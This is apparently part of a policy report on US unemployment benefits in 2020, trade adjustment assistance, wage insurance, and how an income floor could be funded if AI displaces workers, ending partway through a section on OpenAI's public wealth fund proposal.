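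### Six million claims in a week

In early 2020 Americans filed a little over 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits a week. In the last full week of March they filed more than 6 million. The record before the pandemic, set in 1982, was 695,000.

AI is unlikely to cause job losses as sudden as those in the spring of 2020. Ten million losses spread over a year would add about 190,000 claims a week, roughly doubling the normal load. But most people who lost work that spring expected their employers to call them back, and workers displaced by AI might need help for much longer.

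Many states processed claims on mainframe computers running COBOL, a programming language from 1959. New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew it. Senators wanted to replace each worker's full pay for a few months, but the Labor Department warned that many states could not reprogram their systems in time, so Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to every benefit until late July. The average worker earned about $970 a week and the average benefit was about $370, so $600 made up the difference for someone on average pay.

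For everyone else it paid too much or too little. This table assumes a state that pays half of past wages up to $500 a week:

| Old weekly pay | Ordinary benefit | Benefit plus $600 | Share of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% |
| $962 (Ana) | $481 | $1,081 | 112% |
| $2,000 | $500 | $1,100 | 55% |

For four months in 2020, the United States had something close to an income floor for jobless workers, at a rate of at least $31,000 a year, compared with $12,000 in the earlier examples. That year, Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76% of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned at work, and that the median worker could get 145% of their old pay.

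Benefits were often late. Federal standards call for states to make 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, but states fell far short of that for more than two years. In April 2020 the Associated Press found that nearly seven in eight Floridians who had filed over the previous few weeks were still waiting for a decision.

Congress also let programs lapse. The $600 weekly supplement ended in July 2020, and a $300 supplement did not begin until late December. In between, President Trump used disaster relief money to fund up to six weeks of payments. Two other programs expired for a few days that December. As a result, about 185,000 Californians had their benefits cut off early and could not claim again until March, according to *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021).

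### Benefits for the self-employed

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance excludes, such as freelancers, gig workers and graduates whose job offers fell through because of Covid. It paid at least half of the state's average unemployment benefit, a minimum that ranged from $106 a week in Mississippi to $267 in Massachusetts. Claimants also got the $600 weekly supplement while it lasted. Many received only the minimum benefit plus the supplement, because states had no payroll records showing what freelancers had earned.

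States had to build the program from nothing, and some did not start paying until June. At first, claimants only had to declare that they had lost work because of the pandemic, without proving that they had been working. The program paid $131.8 billion in total. It showed that a government can quickly extend benefits to people without an employer, but that it needs a reliable way to check who they are and what they used to earn.

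### Did higher benefits slow the return to work?

Ganong, Noel and colleagues estimated that the extra $600 a week in US unemployment benefits in 2020 lowered total employment by less than 1%. They used JPMorgan Chase bank records to compare people whose benefits rose by different proportions. The effect was small because jobs were scarce and many workplaces were closed, so few people had an offer to turn down.

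A better test came in June 2021, when employers were hiring again and about half of the states ended some or all of the federal benefits early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues followed the bank accounts of people who had been on benefits that April. By early August, the share still receiving benefits was 35 percentage points lower in the states that withdrew than in those that kept paying, but the share in work was only 4.4 points higher, or roughly one extra person in work for every eight who lost benefits. Average benefits fell by $278 a week and earnings rose by $14.

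Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain found a stronger response in the government's household survey. Unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into work about two thirds faster in states that ended the benefits early. But the study covered all unemployed people that age, including many who received no benefits, and the survey reaches few unemployed people in each state. The bank records track the people who lost the benefits, so they are better evidence of what happens when a government ends them.

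Longer benefits might discourage job search more than higher ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, some states paid benefits for up to 99 weeks. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis compared states whose early unemployment figures were right with states that got extra weeks only because theirs were wrong. They estimated that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues instead estimated that ending the extensions in 2014 created 1.8 million jobs. The first approach seems more convincing because the errors in the figures were unrelated to the health of each state's economy.

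### The switch for longer benefits

Since 1970 a standing program called Extended Benefits has been meant to lengthen payments automatically when unemployment is high. In every state, it switches on when

- at least 5% of insured workers have been claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks, and
- that share is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

States can also add triggers that are easier to meet. One takes effect when the ordinary unemployment rate reaches 6.5% and is at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years.

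The basic trigger is slow partly because many unemployed people don't claim benefits. If unemployment reached 10% and only four in ten of the unemployed were on regular benefits, the share the trigger measures would be about 4%, too low to switch the program on. The trigger also requires that share to be at least 120% of its recent average, which works against people in a long slump. If the share rose to 6% and stayed there, by the third year it would only equal its recent average and would no longer meet the requirement.

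The trigger can also switch off while people still need help, because workers who use up their regular benefits drop out of the count when they move to an extension. Bell and colleagues showed this in Minnesota, where the official rate fell to 4.80% in late 2020 and the state stopped paying Extended Benefits to about 25,000 people, most of whom could later move to another pandemic program. With everyone on extensions included, the rate was 7.41% and rising. Between the fall of 2020 and April 2021, Extended Benefits switched off in this way in 33 states and territories, with more than 300,000 people on the program.

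No state has paid Extended Benefits since April 2022. With national unemployment at 4.0%, about 4.25 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 6.5%. Heavy job losses among office workers in a few cities might never trigger the program, and young people who were never hired don't count as claimants. Once triggered, the program adds 13 weeks or half of the state's regular maximum, whichever is less, unless the state has adopted the trigger for very high unemployment. In North Carolina, Ana would get 18 weeks in total.

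Congress usually responds with a temporary program and has done so nine times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It has also ended this aid too soon. The Economic Policy Institute calculated in *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* that 27 states would still have been paying longer benefits in 2014 if the extensions had lasted until state unemployment fell to 6%.

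### Fraud, and what has changed since 2020

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, estimated in its 2023 report *Unemployment Insurance* that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total. Some criminals used stolen identities to claim in several states at once, and the new program for the self-employed was an easy target because applicants did not have to prove their earnings.

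GAO reached the figure by extrapolating from a sample of claims. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that this "likely overestimates the level of fraud", though it did not dispute that fraud was widespread. The department's inspector general estimated that states had paid at least $191 billion improperly, but that total includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the two estimates don't conflict. By May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate.

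Strict checks also harmed people with genuine claims. Around New Year 2021 California froze about 1.1 million suspicious claims, and its Legislative Analyst's Office later found that more than half were genuine. Michigan's automated fraud findings had caused similar harm before the pandemic.

Repairs have been slow. In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to prevent fraud, speed up payments and modernize state systems, but in 2023 it took back hundreds of millions of dollars of aid to states as part of a federal debt limit deal, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). At the time, the Labor Department still had to complete 16 of the 26 improvements GAO had recommended since 2018.

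Between January 2025 and July 2026, Congress passed only one unemployment insurance law, which denies federally funded benefits to people who earned $1 million or more. A bill that would require all states to match claims against national databases is still pending. So is a much larger one from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Don Beyer, which would replace at least 75% of past wages, extend benefits when unemployment reaches 5.5%, and pay $250 a week to self-employed people and new job seekers. The $250 payment is the only provision in these bills that would reach a 22-year-old who has never been hired. As of late 2026, states would handle a new surge of claims with the same benefit formula and the same trigger for extended benefits as in 2020. Many would also use the same kind of computers, because they still run old systems, according to Anthropic.

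### How workers proved that trade took their jobs

Unemployment insurance does not depend on why an employer cut a job, but Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Congress created it in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) describes how it worked in its later years.

1. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Labor Department on behalf of everyone affected at a workplace.
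2. An investigator, who could demand confidential company records, looked for one of three causes. Imports had cut the firm's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or it was a supplier or customer of a firm hit in one of those ways.
3. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job there during a set period could apply for help.

The program's help included free training and, for workers who took the training, up to three years of extended unemployment benefits. From 2009 to 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, about $27,000 each.

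The test for approval changed with the politics of the time. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved no petitions for more than six years, until November 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982 as the Reagan administration took a stricter approach.

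Even at its best, the program did not reach most of the workers it was meant for. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

Studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it reached. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers for four years. Participants earned less while they trained and had only just caught up by the end. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

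Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study followed workers for longer and dealt better with the problem that people who choose training differ from those who don't. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain shrank over time. This method mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for workers whose claims nobody doubted.

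Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire on 1 July 2022. Since then the Labor Department has been unable to approve anyone, but workers kept applying. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program*. The waiting workers included 1,511 at Wells Fargo in San Francisco and 956 at Google.

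### Proving that AI took the job

Suppose Congress revived this program for AI, and Ana is one of 200 claims processors at an insurance company. The company buys an AI system and, six months later, cuts 60 of those jobs. Ana's group files a petition.

The investigator asks the company for its software contract, its staffing plans and the number of claims it handles. Suppose the company has cut its staff from 200 to 140. If it still handles as many claims, AI is the likely cause. But if claims fell by a fifth because the company lost customers, it would have needed only 160 people even without AI, so 40 of the cuts came from lost business and 20 from AI. Nobody can say which 20 people lost their jobs to AI. The government would have to cover all 60, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did when trade was a large enough factor, or turn all 60 away because AI's share of the cuts was below a set threshold.

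Next, the investigator asks why the customers left. If they went to a rival that charges less because it uses AI, AI indirectly caused the other 40 cuts too. Trade investigators could measure imports from customs records, but no agency records how much of a company's work AI does. Hyman and colleagues note that trade investigators already needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Investigators of AI job losses would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, earlier overhiring and ordinary software.

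Employers hold most of the evidence on whether AI caused a layoff, and what they report will depend on the consequences. New York's layoff form has a box for automation, and Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the companies that left it blank in the first year. All three have discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Many employers would probably tick the box if doing so got former staff better benefits at public expense, but they would have even more reason to leave it blank if ticking it raised their taxes.

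The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed a simpler test. The Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and people who lost jobs in them could apply individually or as a group. Ana could show that claims processing is on the list without her employer's records. But the list would lag behind the technology, so it would leave out a receptionist whose employer was the first to replace that job with AI. The test would also cover people in listed occupations who lost their jobs for other reasons, and industries would lobby over the list.

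Leibenluft argues that most help should go to all displaced workers, with only small additions for particular causes. He points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI far more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. His approach is stronger because two people with the same skills face the same job market whatever cost them their last job, and a program that doesn't have to establish the cause can pay them weeks or months sooner. One advantage of paying by cause is that voters may support generous help more readily when they can see who caused the harm.

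### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. It paid half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a $10,000 limit in total. If Ana were 50 and took the $35,000 job in the earlier example, she would get $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above the minimum age of 50 with workers just below it. Some disability insurance rules also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference at the same age among workers whose trade petitions had failed. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the gap closed by the fourth. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just under the minimum age, who earned $68,630. They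 returned to work about three months sooner and did not end up in worse jobs.

The subsidies cost the government less than it saved on unemployment benefits and gained in tax. Part of the saving probably came from the unusually long benefits these workers could otherwise have drawn, so wage insurance attached to ordinary unemployment insurance might not fully pay for itself. The main estimates also come from workers likely to have heard of the program, and the effects were smaller among those less likely to use it.

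Trials abroad found smaller effects. In Canada in the 1990s, researchers randomly offered some displaced workers a subsidy of 75% of their lost pay for two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The effects were modest, mainly because many people could not find suitable work in time. Germany's program covered half of the lost pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before starting the new job. Few did, even after researchers told some of them about the program.

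These rules may explain much of the difference. More than 40% of the eligible American workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. This suggests using a simple design without a short deadline, but no study has tested the American version against a stricter one.

The American program was also tiny. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims qualified, and employers did not know who did. If millions of displaced workers had the same subsidy, they would compete with one another for the same jobs, and employers might offer lower pay, knowing the government would make up half the difference. The $50,000 limit would also exclude many office workers, such as a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000. People who could not find a job would get nothing either, and finding one was the main obstacle for the Canadian workers.

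## What an income floor costs and who would pay

Unemployment insurance costs the United States about $43.5 billion in a year when few people need it. An income floor for every adult would cost far more, but how much more depends on whether one counts gross or net cost.

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, puts the cost of a payment this size at about 11% of GDP. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that paying every person, including children, $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

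### Gross and net cost today

Much of this money would return to the government as tax. Americans earn roughly $13.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so if nobody worked less, the 24% tax in the earlier UBI example would raise $3.24 trillion, the entire gross cost. The table divides adults into five groups, using round numbers that roughly match the national distribution of pay.

| Yearly pay | Adults | Average pay | New tax each | Gain or loss each, after the $12,000 | Whole group |
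|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 million | $0 | $0 | +$12,000 | +$1,140 billion |
| Under $24,000 | 50 million | $15,000 | $3,600 | +$8,400 | +$420 billion |
| $24,000 to $50,000 | 45 million | $40,000 | $9,600 | +$2,400 | +$108 billion |
| $50,000 to $110,000 | 50 million | $75,000 | $18,000 | −$6,000 | −$300 billion |
| Over $110,000 | 30 million | $240,000 | $57,600 | −$45,600 | −$1,368 billion |

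The three lower groups gain a total of $1.67 trillion, and the two upper groups lose the same amount. This net cost is about half the gross cost, or 5% of GDP. The gross figure overstates the burden because it counts Ben's $12,000 as spending, although he pays all of it back.

The net cost would be lower if the floor replaced some existing benefits. About 50 million of the adults without pay are retirees on Social Security, and the average pension is well above $12,000. If the floor only topped up the smaller pensions, the government would save around $600 billion and could cut the new tax to about 20%.

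Even so, the tax rate has to be high. The government can recover the money from people who don't need it only by taxing every dollar they earn, and the rate it needs is

tax rate = floor ÷ average pay per adult = $12,000 ÷ $50,000 = 24%

A floor at the poverty line of $16,000 would need a tax rate of 32%. These rates would be added to existing taxes. Ben already pays 7.65 cents of each extra dollar in payroll tax and 12 cents in federal income tax, so at a 24% rate he would keep about 56 cents. A worker on $75,000, whose top income tax rate is 22%, would keep about 46 cents.

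A negative income tax with the same floor and a 50% withdrawal rate looks cheaper. It would pay $12,000 to each adult without earnings and an average of $4,500 to those earning under $24,000, for a total of $1.37 trillion. A 14% tax on pay above $24,000 would cover it. But part of the saving comes from people in the middle. Ben would get nothing and pay $3,640 in new tax, whereas he breaks even under the UBI. Someone earning $240,000 would pay about $30,000, compared with $45,600 under the UBI. The 50 million lowest earners would lose half of each extra dollar they earn, plus payroll tax.

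Both calculations treat each adult separately, so a surgeon's spouse with no job would receive the full $12,000. Testing household income would save money, but officials would have to find out who lives with whom, and false claims about this are a common source of fraud in Universal Credit.

These sums also assume that people work as much as before. In the OpenResearch trial, for each dollar paid, recipients earned 16 cents less and their households earned 28 cents less. Applied to the $1.67 trillion, those rates would cut total pay by roughly $270 billion to $470 billion a year. Making up the lost revenue from existing taxes and the new one would raise the 24% rate to 25% or 26%. The estimate may be too high, because the 95 million adults without pay have no earnings to lose, or too low, because a permanent payment probably reduces earnings more than a three-year one.

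The trials don't show how the people paying for the floor would respond. If the 80 million adults in the two upper groups earned 5% less because of the new tax, the government would lose roughly another $300 billion. Their response affects the final cost about as much as the recipients' response does, and the evidence on it is weaker.

### The bill when AI takes jobs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030. It separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, from all other workers. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks, and the people it displaces look for work elsewhere, which takes time. The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely companies use it, and how often it replaces workers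 instead of helping them. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025 prices | $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
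| Labor income, compared with no AI | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| $12,000 per adult, as a share of labor income | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| $12,000 per adult, as a share of capital income | 24% | 23% | 20% | 13% |

The dollar GDP figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and the last two rows apply the floor from the previous calculation.

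In the extreme scenario, about 14 million more people are out of work than without AI. Under a negative income tax, the loss of Ana's $50,000-a-year job left the budget $23,500 worse off. If an office worker earning $90,000 lost their job, the cost would be about $37,000, with $12,000 going to the floor and about $25,000 lost in payroll and income tax. If all 14 million had earned that much, the bill would be around $500 billion a year.

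In the model, though, taxes on other workers make up most of the lost revenue. Businesses compete for electricians and nurses, so wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would be without AI, and total labor income hardly changes. A tax on wages would therefore raise about as much as before, even though the economy is a third larger, because all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. This growth would not make a floor funded by wage taxes any easier to afford.

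That result depends on companies quickly building the machines, offices and data centers that make the remaining workers more productive. When Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP rises by 21% and the labor share drops to 41.2%, leaving labor income about 17% lower than without AI. The 24% tax would raise $540 billion less, and payroll tax revenue, now about $1.8 trillion a year, would fall by about $300 billion. The government would have to raise the new tax to 29% to make up the first loss alone, while many of the people paying it were taking pay cuts.

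The model also leaves out the effect of people without wages cutting their spending, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. Lower spending would lead to further layoffs and more claims, so a floor could cost more than the model implies. On the other hand, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The typical answers in a survey of 10,980 Americans produce a result close to the substantial scenario, in which the cost of a floor barely changes.

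Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI improves and spreads. But in the model, nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a government that waited for clear signs would have little time left to prepare.

### Growth and the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues looked further ahead, to 2056. Without any extra effect from AI, the Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%. Their four scenarios add faster productivity growth and change who benefits:

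| Scenario | Who gets the extra income | Fewer people working | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone, in proportion | None | +16% | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2 | The top fifth of earners | None | +16% | 49 points lower |
| 3 | The top fifth of earners | 2% of the labor force | +16% | 49 points lower |
| 4 | Capital owners in the top fifth | 6% of the labor force | +35% | 49 points lower |

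The fourth scenario has twice the productivity gain of the second but does not reduce the debt any further, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the top fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax but would pay about 15% on income from AI capital. Tax breaks lower the rate to about 6% on new equipment, and to about 10% on new equipment and buildings together. The corporate tax and the tax on shareholders' gains add up to about 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits. An even mix of the 10% and 28% rates gives 19%, which the team lowers to 15% to allow for evasion. If the extra income were split between wages and capital and taxed at the ordinary 25.9% rate, debt would end up 94 points lower instead of 49.

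These estimates give a rough idea of how much economic growth would contribute to the cost of the floor. In the fourth scenario, GDP is 9% higher after ten years, and 15% of the extra income is about 1.2% of GDP. After thirty years, it is about 4%. The floor's net cost is about 5% of GDP if Congress raises the payment in line with the economy. So even in this scenario, growth would pay for only about a quarter of the floor after ten years.

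Some of the money may also be needed for other programs. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, 30 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions for people already retired rise with prices, not wages, and fewer people qualify for health coverage as incomes grow. But for decades Congress has kept most kinds of spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable as a share of GDP. To spend the gains from growth on an income floor, lawmakers would have to let spending on schools, roads and defense shrink as a share of GDP.

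### What else a government could tax

Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment?* reports that Anthropic expects governments facing very high unemployment would need "new sources of tax revenue". A higher tax on wages would be the simplest to collect, but it would make hiring people more expensive relative to using software, which isn't subject to payroll tax.

**Capital.** In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital income in 2030 is almost $11 trillion higher than without AI. Roughly a third of that goes to replacing worn-out equipment, which companies can deduct from their taxable profits. Taxing the remaining $7.5 trillion at 15% would raise about $1.1 trillion a year, two thirds of the floor's net cost. A 33% rate would raise about $2.5 trillion, more than the full net cost.

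The objection to a higher rate is that it discourages some investment, and that owners can move profits or whole businesses abroad unless other countries raise their rates too. Some tax changes would avoid part of this problem. For instance, heirs now pay no tax on gains that built up during the previous owner's life, and ending that rule would give investors little reason to build fewer data centers.

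*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) concludes that taxes on spending may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labor. These taxes reach the owners of AI when they spend their gains, and they don't penalize investment. *The future of tax policy* (2026), by the same authors, argues for the same reason that governments should tax the AI services that households buy but not the AI that companies use in production.

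Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a 10% sales tax on everything would raise about $2 trillion. But recipients of an income floor would pay the tax too. It would take nearly $1,100 a year from someone living on $12,000, and Congress would have to raise the payment to preserve its buying power. Korinek and Lockwood also expect human consumption to become a weaker source of revenue in the longer run if AI systems themselves come to control a growing share of resources.

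Several American politicians and executives have proposed taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) collects objections to this. AI companies define their own tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the work. The price per token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. A tax on American providers would also help their foreign competitors.

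A percentage of sales avoids the first two problems but not the third, and it would raise little at the rates people have proposed. Dario Amodei has suggested 3% of AI companies' revenue from model use. To cover the floor's net cost at that rate, the companies would need sales of $56 trillion a year, far more than US GDP.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, doubt that a token tax would last. Companies can copy AI software at almost no cost, but they have to build chips and robots. Once AI can do all essential work, hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners collect most of the income. On this view, a token tax could help for some years, but a permanent floor would need a tax on capital that includes the hardware.

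A tax on excess profits, meaning profits above a normal return, does little harm in principle, because an investment that earns far more than it needs to is still worth making after tax. But officials would have to decide what a normal return is for a company that spent years losing money on research. A special rate for AI companies would also require a definition of an AI company, and most large firms might soon fit it.

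### Would a floor change how many people companies replace?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition leads companies to automate so much that it hurts even their own profits, and that a UBI would not stop them.

Suppose seven companies compete, and their workers spend half their income on what these companies sell. One company saves $35,000 a year by replacing Ana, who costs $50,000, with AI that costs $15,000. Ana recovers 30% of her old pay from other work or benefits, so her income drops by $35,000 and the seven companies together lose $17,500 in sales. The company that dismissed her bears only a seventh of that loss, $2,500.

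Each further job is harder to automate. A company acting alone keeps automating until the difficulty of the next job costs it $32,500, which is its saving on that job minus its own share of the lost sales. The seven companies together would do best to stop when that cost reaches $17,500. They automate more than that because six sevenths of the sales lost from each layoff are lost by the company's rivals.

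A UBI pays Ana $12,000 whether or not she has a job. Her income still drops by the same amount when she is dismissed, so the companies' choice doesn't change. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it.

Aid that goes only to displaced workers does change the result. If it raised Ana's recovered income to 70% of her old pay, the companies together would lose only $7,500 in sales. Each company would automate slightly more than before, up to a difficulty of about $33,900 a job, but the limit that is best for all seven together would rise to $27,500. The gap between the two limits narrows because each layoff does less harm. Only a tax on each automated job, here $15,000, would bring the companies down to the limit that is best for them all.

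The result depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would mean that companies automate too little. The model also assumes that owners spend little of their extra profit in the same market. Its advice on taxes is hard to apply because officials would need to decide which jobs AI had replaced, the same problem that would make an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance so difficult to run. The model does establish that a UBI is a way to support people after layoffs and shouldn't be expected to slow them.

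### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

The United States can at least hope to tax the companies that gain from AI. A country that imports its AI loses the tax on displaced workers' wages and may be able to tax few of the new profits.

If a British marketing firm pays a designer £40,000, the government collects about £12,900 a year on that job in income tax and National Insurance. Suppose the firm replaces the designer with an AI service that costs £15,000 a year, billed by the provider's Irish subsidiary. If the firm keeps the whole saving of about £30,000, including employer National Insurance, corporation tax at 25% brings in around £7,600, so the Treasury is £5,300 a year worse off before it pays the designer any benefits. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to its customers, the Treasury loses most of the £7,600 too. The firm can deduct the £15,000 fee from its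 taxable profit in Britain, and the provider's profit on the fee is taxable somewhere else.

Wossnig simulated an economy, with Britain in mind, in which a foreign owner holds the AI models. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing power mostly missed the owner's income from those models. Only a levy on AI sales to British customers or a tax withheld from licence fees sent abroad reached it. In the long run, foreigners also came to own about 70% of the country's capital, and a state that promised a universal income funded by a 15% income tax ended up with runaway debt. The model is stylized, and Wossnig chose the size of the foreign owner's profit as an illustration.

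But the charges that work are small. Britain's digital services tax is 2% of sales, which would raise £300 on the designer's replacement. The 10% rate in the simulation would raise only £1,500. Tax treaties often limit what a country can withhold from licence fees, and the United States has threatened tariffs over levies on its technology companies.

Some countries could not use even these charges. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the jobs, but the AI, the customers and the savings are all in the United States, so the Philippine government has no sale to tax. It could get a share only through an international agreement, and Growiec and colleagues note that many of the proposed taxes on capital would need cooperation between countries anyway.

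### The years between the layoffs and the revenue

Job losses reduce tax revenue within weeks, but taxes on AI profits may take years to arrive. The leading AI companies have been spending more than they earn, and Wossnig notes that they did not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. Companies that buy AI equipment can deduct much of its cost early. Investors owe tax on their gains only when they sell, which could be decades later or never.

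The federal government could borrow to cover the gap. Supporting the extreme scenario's 14 million displaced workers for three years, at about $500 billion a year, would add roughly 5% of GDP to the national debt. That is about twice what the three rounds of pandemic relief checks cost, which is large but within the country's experience. Borrowing might cost more than usual, because heavy spending on data centers and power stations during an AI boom could push up interest rates. States have less room to borrow because their own rules require them to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so a state-run floor would come under pressure to shrink just as more people needed it.

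The debt is safe only if the revenue eventually arrives. The United States could reasonably expect it to if Congress passed the taxes before the companies and their owners had time to lobby against them or move their profits. A country that imports its AI would be borrowing against revenue it may never collect.

### Will growth pay for it?

The most hopeful response to these figures is that a country with mass displacement would also be much richer. Anthropic makes this argument about its extreme scenario, in which the difficulty is sharing the gains rather than producing them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the economy would gain almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore those workers' incomes to what they would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off.

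The arithmetic is sound, but 9% of GDP is about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together, and the team says that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. The money is available in that scenario only because the economy grows by 15% a year. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) presents a model of how growth could fall short. In the model, automation raises total consumption when it makes the economy much more productive and many people own a share of the gains, but lowers it when the gains are smaller and few people own them. Bayraktar roughly estimates from current data that the United States is near the boundary between the two.

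Nayebi estimates that AI profits alone could fund $12,000 for every adult if AI became about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on the tasks that machines can do. If the public captured a third of AI income instead of about 15%, AI would need to be only about 3.2 times as productive.

The first figure is too optimistic by the model's own formula. The model assumes that 60% of AI income goes on running costs and that the government gets 14.5% of the rest, which is 5.8 cents of each dollar. At that rate, raising 11% of GDP would require AI income nearly twice as large as the whole economy, which is impossible. If the government captured a third instead, AI income would need to be about 83% of GDP. Covering only the floor's net cost of about 5% of GDP would lower that to about 38%, which is at least conceivable. The assumption about running costs is harsh, because that money goes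 to chip makers and power companies, which the government can also tax. The correction doesn't change Nayebi's broader conclusion that how much the public captures matters at least as much as how good AI becomes.

Growth also makes a floor look cheap partly because the payment is fixed. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the cost of paying every adult $12,000 falls from 9.7% of GDP to 7.3%. If the payment grew with the economy, it would be about $15,900 by 2030 and would still cost 9.7%. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would soon lose its importance in a fast-growing economy, and that the owners of capital would lobby for it to grow more slowly than their own income. Iran never raised its fuel payments in line with prices, and Alaska departed from its dividend formula in 2016, after oil prices collapsed.

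## Proposals to share AI wealth, tested against the evidence

Economic growth would pay for more of an income floor if the public collected a larger share of it than today's taxes bring in. The best-known plans of 2026 mostly try to do that by having a public fund, the government or individual citizens own shares in AI companies, so that they gain when those companies grow. OpenAI and Anthropic also want stronger benefits for people who lose their jobs.

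### OpenAI's fund and Altman's 5% offer

Two of the 20 policy ideas OpenAI published in April 2026 concern income directly. One is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to every citizen. OpenAI did not settle where the fund's first money would come from. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company wants policymakers and AI companies to work that out together.

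Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested that companies above a certain size give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund each year. If they issued new shares to do this, the fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27. Investors would have time to adjust, but the fund would own too little in its first years to pay out much.

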